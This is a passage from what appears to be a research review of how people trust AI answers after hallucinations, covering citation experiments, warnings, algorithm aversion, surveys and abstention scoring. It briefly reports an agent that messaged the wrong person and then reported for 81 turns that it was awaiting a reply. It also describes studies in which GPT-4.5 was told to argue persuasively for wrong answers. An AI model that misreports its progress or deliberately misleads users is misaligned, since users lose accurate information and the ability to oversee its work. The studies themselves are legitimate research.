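Noticing bad citations does not seem to explain the 0.27-point drop in average trust that Ding and colleagues found with random citations. All the citations were bad, which is easier to notice than one bad link, but participants could not tell a random citation from a relevant one unless they hovered over its number. They checked about a tenth of the answers, so each checked answer would have had to lose about 2.7 points for those checks alone to cause the drop. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Trust also did not fall significantly in the answers that followed a check.

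Most of the penalty for random citations is therefore unexplained and may be due to chance. The comparison is between groups of 87 and 110 people, and Ding and colleagues treated the ten ratings from each person as independent. In Li and Aral's data, the reshuffling test implies that a similar assumption roughly halved the margin of error. If the same is true here, citations in general would still have a significant effect on trust, but the penalty for random ones would not be significant, so the two experiments may not conflict.

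If the penalty is real, it has several possible explanations. People who ask their own questions may know enough about the subject to recognise an odd web address. An irrelevant page may also damage trust more than a broken link, which readers could dismiss as a technical fault. Li and Aral's estimate for irrelevant pages is too imprecise to rule this out, because it comes from only two queries. The number of bad citations in an answer may matter too. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their results can't show which would make readers notice bad citations.

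Both experiments suggest that most people respond to the presence of a citation without examining it. This matters most when the cited page doesn't support the claim, because readers can detect that only by opening the page.

### Adding an expression of doubt

A product could prompt readers to check citations more often by admitting that it may be wrong. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park presented at a workshop in November 2025, tested this idea. Six people answered obscure quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure", and some cited an unrelated page instead of a supporting one. Participants could click to view the source and then had to accept or reject the answer, so the study tested whether they relied on the answers as well as whether they checked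 the sources.

Participants viewed the source for 70 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 30 percent of those that did not. After viewing it, they accepted 58 percent of answers with a matching citation and 16 percent of those with a mismatched one. The table shows how often they accepted all answers, whether or not they viewed the source.

| Citation | With "I'm not sure" | Without it |
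|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Does not match | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Sohn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that expressed doubt reduces reliance mainly when the citation is wrong. Each cell covers 60 answers, so the number of accepted answers fell by four with matching citations and by six with mismatched ones. Their interpretation therefore depends on a difference of two answers, and they report no significance tests.

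The figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants accepted nearly all the unchecked answers with mismatched citations but only about 62 percent of those with matching citations, even though they could not tell the two apart without viewing the source. Either the questions in the two conditions differed in some other way or the counts contain an error.

The pilot leaves out the most important result for calibrated trust, which is whether people accepted more correct answers and fewer false ones. A correct answer can have an irrelevant citation, and someone who rejects the answer for that reason has judged the evidence sensibly but ends up worse off. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" can directly improve decisions only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong. Otherwise, it helps only if it leads people to check a source that settles the question.

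### Warning people in advance

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes another approach, tested in an experiment at Boston University. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. The warning made the students significantly more likely to verify its summaries, but not its answers to the mathematics problems, which they seldom checked.

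Some students told the researchers that they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which was meant to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told the magazine that "awareness alone isn't enough" and that competing pressures had overridden the warning. This fits Lee and See's point that lack of time affects reliance separately from trust. It may also help explain why lawyers still cite invented cases in court filings after years of publicity and sanctions.

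The article gives neither the number of students nor their rates of checking, so the size of the effect is unclear. A significant result on one task and a non-significant result on another do not prove that the warning worked better on the first. The real effects could be similar if the mathematics result was less precise.

Another experiment supports the finding that warnings have little effect on mathematics. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some final-year high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1 percent of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this rate.

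A warning's effect on trust can also differ from its effect on how much AI content influences people. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning lowered their stated trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce a misleading article's influence on their reasoning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people. Warnings roughly halved the effect of a persuasive AI conversation on political attitudes and beliefs, while overall trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, a statistically non-significant change.

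The two teams used different warnings and measures of influence, so their results do not contradict each other. The results do show that a change in stated trust is a poor substitute for measuring which answers people accept. A citation that raises trust by 0.09 points might lead people to accept many more false answers or hardly any more.

### What one session cannot show

Li and Aral looked for a link between trust and behaviour. People with more trust in an answer clicked slightly more, and each extra point of trust went with about one second less on the page. Trust explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in either measure. Both measures are also rough, because the page included the rating questions, and neither shows whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

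Participants took a median of about 11 minutes in Li and Aral's experiment and 17 minutes in Ding and colleagues'. They had nothing to lose by trusting a wrong answer, and the researchers did not tell them during the experiments which answers were wrong. These experiments therefore cannot show how trust changes once someone discovers an error, or several in a row. Li and Aral also warned everyone at the start that some information might be fictitious, which may have made people more cautious than they would be at home.

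The experiments also provide weak, conflicting evidence about habit. In Li and Aral's experiment, references made people spend longer on the first three answers, but the difference later shrank. Ding and colleagues expected people to check less often over the ten questions but found no clear change. Neither result is strong evidence about someone who has used the same search tool every day for a year. Regular users might stop noticing citations, or they might learn which kinds of answers need checking.

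Longer studies can reveal changes that a single session would miss. MIT News describes a month-long study in which people used AI systems to verify facts. By the end, they were worse at detecting misinformation without the AI. Someone who loses this skill may miss more errors even if their trust in the system stays the same.

Researchers can also study people's ordinary searches. Li and Aral wrote that only search engines could test designs in real use and were unlikely to publish the results. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since reported a field experiment on how AI Overviews affect users' behaviour and visits to publishers' websites. A similar experiment that varied the citations could measure how often people open a source before relying on an answer, and whether they do so less often as they get used to the product.

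## Experiments on trust after users meet errors

In the citation experiments, participants did not learn during the session which answers were wrong. Older research on people who do see a system's errors has produced mixed findings. Forecasting studies suggest that people abandon an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, while studies of cockpit automation suggest that people keep following the automation.

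### Dropping a good algorithm, following a faulty aid

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done. Some made 15 practice forecasts, some watched the model make 15, and some did both, learning the true result each time. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new students.

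People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's forecasts of a student's percentile were off by an average of 23 points, and the participants' own were off by 27. Confidence in the model was about 2.5 out of 5 among people who had watched it and 3.0 in the control group. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

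The same thing happened when the alternative was another person's forecasts. It also happened in a task about airline traffic, where people's errors were about twice the model's. Among participants who had seen the model forecast better, the effect was significant in the larger of the two airline studies but not in the smaller one.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people, so the aversion that follows errors is not a general dislike of machines. They object that others cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. In the 2015 paper, the control group, which had seen no errors, also had more confidence in the model than in themselves. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappears as the AI errors people learn about get smaller.

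Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes the opposite behaviour. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported positions on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments never were. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions from the aid that their instruments contradicted.

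The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 percent when it was 94 percent, but they followed it anyway. Lee and See describe this gap between trust and reliance. The students could have discovered each mistake only by checking the gauges or the map while busy with other things, whereas in the forecasting studies the researchers showed people the true result every time.

### Wrong advice with and without feedback

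Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments that tested directly whether such feedback makes the difference. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to choose which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

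In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer the researchers had chosen. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

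| Experiment and adviser | Correct answer shown after each question | Participant's confidence on fifth question | Adviser had been right every time | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |
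| 4, human | Yes | High | 51% | 45% | – |

The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 relied only slightly less on an adviser with a bad record. Students who saw the AI make four errors in a row rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still took its advice on the fifth answer. About 40 percent would have switched by chance, because they were unsure of that answer. These students also thought it about equally likely that the AI was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

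Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. Even so, when the AI disagreed with students on the first question, it persuaded 88 percent of them if it was right but only 54 percent if it was wrong. At the end, students also judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the others. But their doubts about particular answers did not make them warier of the next answer.

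The first two experiments took place at different times, so something other than feedback could have caused the difference between their results. Experiment 3 removed that problem by randomly assigning 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It also made persuasion harder by having the AI always argue for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average). With feedback, a bad record cut the AI's persuasion rate from 67 to 21 percent. Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than the one that had always been right, but the difference was not significant. Across all track records, the AI without feedback changed the answers of 89 percent of unsure participants and 44 percent of confident ones.

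About one person in five (21 percent) seems to have given up a correct answer to follow an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues point out that this rate is not significantly above chance. But chance alone would have moved only about 3 percent of people this confident, and the group had only about 50 members, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Some participants in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation. Hints changed 17 percent of answers overall, and conversations changed 42 percent. When participants received feedback, a bad record made both less persuasive, cutting the success rate of hints from 25 to 6 percent. People seem to learn how reliable a source is in much the same way whether or not it argues with them, and a fluent argument then makes the source more persuasive.

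These percentages are not a reliable guide to ordinary products. The researchers had told the AI to mislead people, whereas products that hallucinate are not normally instructed to defend their errors. Participants also gained nothing by being right, and each had only five short conversations. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more useful because these limits applied equally to both groups.

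### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. When the adviser disagreed with them, people were 35 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer if it had been wrong half the time than if it had a perfect record. For human advisers, the difference was six points, which could be chance. This resembles the finding that people forgive a person's errors more readily than an algorithm's. However, on the first question, 83 percent of people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them, compared with 50 percent for a human adviser. Even the AI that had been wrong half the time persuaded slightly more people than a human with a perfect record.

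The quality of the arguments is a better explanation for this than prejudice for or against machines. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. A record of right answers may do little to help an adviser whose reasons are unconvincing. Prejudice is an unlikely explanation because nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had. Nearly all of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, but so did about half of those talking to a person.

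People's high initial trust matters for new products. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the AI proved itself, but trust in an AI with a perfect record rose only from 83 to 90 percent, which was not significant. The 83 percent is a little inflated because the AI was mostly right on the first question. A fairer baseline of 74 percent suggests that trust did grow somewhat. An earlier experiment, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), also found that when people saw the outcomes, their trust generally rose as the AI proved accurate, but it dropped on the next task whenever relying on the AI had backfired.

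### Confident errors and slow recovery

Language models often state false things in the same assured tone as true ones. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study how misplaced confidence affects trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers.

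The AI was normally right 70 percent of the time and showed more confidence when it was right. After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers given with 70 to 100 percent confidence, and another saw five right answers given with 10 to 40 percent confidence. The remaining 45 questions were normal for everyone.

Participants who had met the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw only normal questions. The hesitant right answers lowered bets less, but reduced later earnings by a similar amount. Participants later earned 4.0 cents per question after the confident errors and 4.2 cents after the hesitant right answers, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

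The experiment compared confident wrong answers with hesitant right ones. Because these differ in both confidence and accuracy, the comparison can't show whether confident errors damage trust more than hesitant errors do. The best evidence on hesitant errors comes from the control group, whose AI was wrong 30 percent of the time, always with confidence of 55 percent or less. People's bets still rose, which suggests that users tolerate errors that come with a warning, although these errors were scattered among right answers rather than occurring five in a row.

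Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. One error had no significant effect, while three lowered bets by about 0.8 cents and five by 1.4. Bets showed no sign of recovery after five errors, averaging 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it. People's judgement improved from 86 to 90 percent correct, so they had learned to read the AI's confidence again but would not bet as much on it. Since they were betting on their own judgement, they may have lost faith in themselves as well as in the AI. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" here means that trust did not return within a few minutes, and nobody tested whether it had returned by the next day.

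Distrust also spread from one subject to another. In a version of the experiment that mixed mathematics with trivia, confident errors in one subject lowered bets on that subject by 0.94 cents and on the other by 0.53 cents. A user who notices a chatbot's wrong calculation may therefore start to doubt its correct answers about history.

### Apologies, explanations and control

If good answers restore trust slowly, a product could try to repair it by apologising or explaining what went wrong. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) summarises a study of robots, led by Jihwan Kim, that compared the two. Apologetic, emotional responses raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations improved people's understanding and their confidence about later tasks but could feel cold on their own, and combining the two approaches worked best.

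Hill and colleagues then wrote instructions that told a chatbot to identify its error, reassure the user and continue, in a tone suited to the task. Its replies scored 76.7 percent on their quality scale, compared with 48.9 percent without the instructions. These scores are weak evidence about trust because no users took part and AI models did the scoring, on four conversations per version. The "error" was a message from the researchers objecting to the chatbot's answer, whether or not the answer was wrong, so a chatbot could score well by apologising for a correct answer.

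Even an apology that restores trust may not help the user. If a product is as unreliable after the apology as before, users who forgive it will miss more of its errors. Restoring trust improves calibration only when users trust the product less than its reliability warrants, as they did in the forecasting studies. In such cases, giving people some control seems to help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al.) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

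### When an AI corrects a person

A product can also correct an error before it does any harm. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested who gains and who loses trust when an AI catches a human expert's mistake. Each of 157 participants played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course. The adviser then caught the mistake by consulting a rule book or by asking an AI to check the schedule, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

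Participants trusted the adviser less when there was a mistake. Without an AI, the adviser's average trust rating was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser consulted the AI, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between participants who had seen it catch a mistake and those who had not.

Automatic correction may have reduced the effect of a mistake. On a seven-point scale, a mistake lowered people's willingness to use the adviser again by about 2.0 points without an AI, 1.2 points when the adviser consulted one, and 0.6 points when the AI stepped in by itself. These differences were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

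Kim and colleagues infer that people hold the human adviser responsible, but they measured trust, not blame. The AI was also always right, which gave participants little to judge it by. The reverse case, where a lawyer or support agent passes on an AI's error, would need its own experiment. The loss of trust here came entirely from seeing the mistake, because the final schedule was valid either way. That gives a company a reason to correct errors quietly, which would protect its reputation but leave users with too high an opinion of it.

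### What users of each product find out

Most of these results would make sense if trust responds to the errors users learn about, rather than to all the errors a system makes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people every outcome, and people rejected the algorithm. Skitka's students had to find the errors themselves, and they often followed the aid when it was wrong. Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues is the strongest evidence because it assigned feedback at random.

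But feedback does not guarantee calibrated trust. It led people to avoid a forecaster that was better than they were, and most of the unsure students in Experiment 1 still followed an adviser that was always wrong despite receiving feedback. To act on their distrust, people also need some other basis for an answer.

None of these experiments compares the four kinds of product, so applying their results to those products is inference. Suppose a research tool errs in 20 percent of its answers and users learn of one error in ten, so it seems to them to be wrong 2 percent of the time. If a coding tool errs in 10 percent of its programs and users learn of eight errors in ten, it seems to be wrong 8 percent of the time. Users would then trust the research tool more, even though it is less accurate.

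Code gives the quickest feedback, since a call to an invented function usually fails as soon as the program reaches it. After a few such crashes, developers will probably become warier, perhaps even of correct code. But there is no crash to alert them when a program runs and gives a wrong result, so they could learn to watch for invented functions while still trusting bad calculations.

When a product cites retrieved sources, users can check its answer by opening the cited page, but participants in the citation experiments seldom did. A lawyer may first learn from a judge that a case was invented, long after citing it in a filing.

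An agent's user often sees only a final report. One agent wrote to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its user would have seen no sign of the mistake and might well have blamed the colleague for not answering. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about job applications and business decisions, where a bad outcome has many possible causes besides bad advice.

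People who use a customer support bot probably get the least feedback on whether its answers are right. Moffatt learned that the airline's chatbot was wrong only because the airline refused the claim he made based on its answer. Many customers also contact a company too rarely to use what they learn from one bad answer. The company receives everyone's complaints, so it can notice its bot's repeated mistakes much more easily than any single customer can.

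## What users say in surveys and interviews

The experiments on errors lasted minutes, and the researchers chose what went wrong. Surveys can cover months of ordinary use, but respondents can report only the errors they noticed.

### Trust after hallucinations in everyday use

Ryser and colleagues ran an online survey about ChatGPT and similar systems between December 2024 and January 2025. They recruited 192 people through their university, LinkedIn and email, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland. The survey had four multiple-choice questions and 11 open ones, all optional. One researcher sorted the written answers into themes, and another checked the sorting. Five people had never used a language model and answered only a question about why, so the results cover the other 187.

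Of the participants, 49 percent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss and 31 percent a large one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation instead of losing it altogether. But unchanged trust was not always high, since some participants had been sceptical from the start. Only 68 percent were sure they had experienced a hallucination. Within that group, the share whose trust was unchanged could be anywhere from about 25 to 72 percent, depending on how the remaining participants answered.

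The survey itself also affected the answers. It included an example of a hallucination, and 18 percent of participants had not known the concept before. One participant wrote that the example cast doubt on every answer AI had ever given them. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. Ryser and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not report how many people lost trust this way. The 31 percent therefore includes reactions to both past errors and the questionnaire, and nobody followed up to see whether the reactions to the questionnaire lasted.

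### Stakes, expertise and intuition

A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on how serious a mistake would be. One trusted ChatGPT 100 percent when an error would not matter and 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be right. ChatGPT does not become more accurate because a question is unimportant, so the difference is in how much the participant relied on it. Checking based on the stakes is still a sensible way to limit harm, provided the user can tell in advance which answers matter.

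Expertise lets people spot some errors without looking anything up. One participant checked more often when they did not know enough to judge the answer. But Ryser and colleagues found that people who never checked mostly seemed to lack the relevant knowledge. One assumed that ChatGPT was reputable, and another that its information came from valid Google sources. So the people who most need to check may be the least likely to realise it.

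Ryser and colleagues add intuition to the factors that earlier research had linked to trust. Fewer than ten people mentioned using intuition or common sense to detect hallucinations, though others described following a gut feeling when deciding what to check. The researchers recommend relying on intuition when checking is not feasible, but warn that it can create false confidence. This recommendation goes further than their evidence, because they did not test whether people's intuitions were correct. Intuition can catch an answer that sounds odd, but it can miss an invented reference that sounds plausible because it uses familiar names and a well-known journal.

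### Developers use AI more than they trust it

Stack Overflow surveys tens of thousands of developers every year. The table combines its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) with the next two editions, Stack Overflow (2025) and Stack Overflow (2026). The 2026 usage figure comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an analysis of the same survey by Ardan Labs, a training company.

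| Survey | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of the output | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 30% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 83% | Different question | Different question |

Much of the fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the roughly 37,600 who said they used AI tools, so Stack Overflow apparently asked only users. In 2025 nearly everyone answered, including the 21.5 percent who did not use AI. In the extreme case where all those non-users distrusted AI, about 42 percent of users trusted it and 31 percent distrusted it, almost the same as a year earlier. Some non-users presumably had no opinion, so trust among users probably did fall, but by less than the ten points in the table.

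Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) suggests another explanation for a similar fall among students, which is that a neutral answer option was added in 2025. But the 2024 question already had a neutral option.

The 2026 survey cannot settle the matter, because Stack Overflow replaced the scale with a list of conditions. Of 14,304 people, 48.0 percent said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3 percent trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and the same share trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Only 6.6 percent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, while 12.3 percent did not trust it for most tasks. Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and reports that 87 percent have some trust, "a huge increase from 31%" the year before. The two figures are not comparable, because a developer who tests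 everything could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

People can use AI more while trusting it less if checking its output is quick. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code by hand, or 10 minutes to have AI generate it and then test it. If the AI's version fails, the developer writes the code by hand. Someone who expects half the attempts to fail still spends only 25 minutes on average (10 + 0.5 × 30). AI saves time if more than a third of attempts work. If generating and testing take only five minutes, it saves time if more than one attempt in six works, so faster tools can attract developers who trust them less.

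The calculation wrongly assumes that the tests find every failure. In 2025, 66 percent of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45 percent said debugging AI code took more time. Use may also be rising because employers expect it.

These respondents are not a random sample of developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also changed its question about use in 2026, from AI in the "development process" to AI in the respondent's "role at work", so the rise from 79 to 83 percent is approximate.

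### Little evidence on planning by agents

Stack Overflow's surveys also cover AI agents, but their questions are mostly about accuracy in general. In 2025, 87 percent of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents, including 57 percent who strongly agreed. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller poll of 1,100 people in April 2026. Strong concern had fallen to 47 percent, while use of agents at work had risen from 31 to 59 percent. The exact size of the fall in concern is doubtful, because strong concern was no higher than 41 percent in any of the five jobs in the poll's breakdown. In the same poll, 63 percent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

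The closest question about planning concerns software projects. Stack Overflow's headline figure for 2025 is that 69 percent did not plan to use AI for project planning, but this apparently excludes people who had not ruled out AI for any task. The published counts imply that the figure is about 59 percent among everyone who answered about project planning. Both figures measure intentions and do not show whether people had seen an agent act on a false assumption.

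### AI search and chatbot news

The best survey evidence on AI search comes from the Pew Research Center, a US research institute that surveyed 5,166 US adults in August 2026. Reed (2026) describes Pew's panel in *Methodology* as nationally representative and randomly selected, so the results are a better guide to the general public than Stack Overflow's survey is to developers.

Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 59 percent of adults saw these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45 percent in 2025. Among people who had seen them, 58 percent had at least some trust in the information, up from 53 percent. Only a quarter found the summaries extremely or very useful, and about half somewhat useful. The rise in trust does not show that individuals changed their minds, because the group that had seen the summaries may also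 have changed as the summaries spread. Pew did not check the summaries' accuracy, so the results also do not show whether people's trust matched it better or worse than before.

In the same survey, 15 percent of adults got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that, among people who ever get news this way, 57 percent at least sometimes saw information they thought was inaccurate. This is a share of users, so it cannot be compared with the European broadcasters' finding that 45 percent of answers had significant problems. Someone who reads hundreds of answers and doubts three of them could reply "sometimes". People also miss errors and doubt some true statements. According to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarised Pew's results, 29 percent of chatbot news users found it easy to tell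 what was true, 36 percent found it difficult and 34 percent were not sure.

None of these surveys measured how much customers trust support bots, and the results for search may not apply to them. A customer's trust in a bot is hard to separate from their trust in the company.

### The System Hallucination Scale

Survey results are hard to compare because their questions are worded differently. Müller, Steiger and colleagues propose a standard questionnaire in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, first released in March 2026. It measures how reliable a system's output seems to someone who has just used it.

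The scale has ten statements in five pairs, one favourable and one unfavourable. The pairs cover factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and whether the system responds to correction. Users rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and each pair gives

score = (favourable rating − unfavourable rating) / 4

For example, if a user agrees (+1) that sources were easy to find and verify, and disagrees (−1) that the system often omitted or invented them, the score for sources is 0.5. The overall score is the average of the five scores and runs from −1 to +1.

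Müller and colleagues tested the scale with 193 adults who had no professional experience in AI. Each person used two of five chatbots for 15 minutes each, asking questions whose answers they could check and trick questions about things that did not exist. The average score was 0.24, with the highest score for factual accuracy (0.34) and the lowest for deceptive presentation (0.09). Users agreed after 44 percent of the sessions that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading manner, but after only 23 percent that it had frequently produced false information. The trick questions probably lowered the scores, so the scores do not represent ordinary use.

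The low score for presentation may be partly due to the wording. One of the two statements users rated was that false information was "easy to recognize", and users who noticed none had no clear way to answer. This pair of statements also received the least consistent ratings.

The ten ratings tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum), which suggests they measure something in common. This consistency does not show that the users were right, and Müller and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with the chatbots' actual errors. They expect a correlation of at least 0.40 with factual precision, and say the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.20.

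Perceived reliability can differ from measured reliability because users can judge only by the errors they notice. Users could rate a chatbot that makes plausible mistakes as more reliable than one that makes just as many absurd ones.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys can show how widely attitudes vary, but people's accounts of their own behaviour are less reliable. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38 percent said they always verified what a language model told them, and 11 percent said they never did. Some of those who said they always checked also said they accepted its summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG in which 66 percent of employees relied on such output without checking it.

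People also ask for sources more than they seem to use them. In the 2026 developer survey, 93 percent of respondents said source attribution was at least somewhat important for trusting AI answers, and a fifth of Ryser and colleagues' participants suggested that models cite sources consistently. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants hovered over a citation in only about a tenth of the answers that had one. These studies involved different people and tasks, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people who want citations check them.

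It is also hard to establish why frequent users tend to trust AI more. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71 percent of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47 percent of weekly users and 38 percent of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more often.

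Records of behaviour don't depend on self-report, but they also need interpreting. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that, in data from March 2025, people who encountered an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. They may have trusted the summary, or they may have been asking simpler questions. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. To measure reliance on false answers, researchers would also need to determine which answers in the logs were wrong and what the users did next.

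## How the risks are weighted

A product that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Companies therefore have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and whether some wrong answers are worse than others. These decisions can change which product looks best even when the errors stay the same.

### Wrong answers against refusals

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns nothing. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than k/(k + 1), so the model should answer only when its confidence is above that threshold. If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 50 percent. At four points it is 80 percent, and at nine points it is 90 percent. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets k at zero, so any guess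 with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The choice of k depends on how people will use the answer. With k = 4, one wrong answer cancels out four right ones. That might suit a tool for looking up company policies, but it is probably too lenient for drug doses and too strict for suggesting film titles.

The threshold also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested five openly available models on questions about medical images, such as X-rays and pathology slides, and accepted every answer with a confidence score of at least 0.8. If the scores had been accurate, no more than 20 percent of the accepted answers should have been wrong. More than 20 percent were wrong in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure that had any accepted answers.

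A hospital could find a safer threshold by having staff grade the model's answers to a sample of the hospital's own questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this with 1,000 graded questions from one of the sets. They could guarantee an error rate of at most 20 percent for only 38 percent of the five models' answers, and could not guarantee 5 percent for any. The models' accuracy was only 31 to 72 percent, so the guarantees should cover more answers from better models. But having a model answer only when its confidence is at least 80 percent does not by itself limit errors to 20 percent.

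### Three retrieval products under a penalty

In August 2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* applied this scoring to three commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. The products came from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, which employs all three of the paper's authors. Each product received the same 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 short factual questions three times. The researchers gave the products no information about the penalty, so the test measures how readily each product, as sold, declines to answer.

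| Product | Accuracy (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google | 0.968 | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

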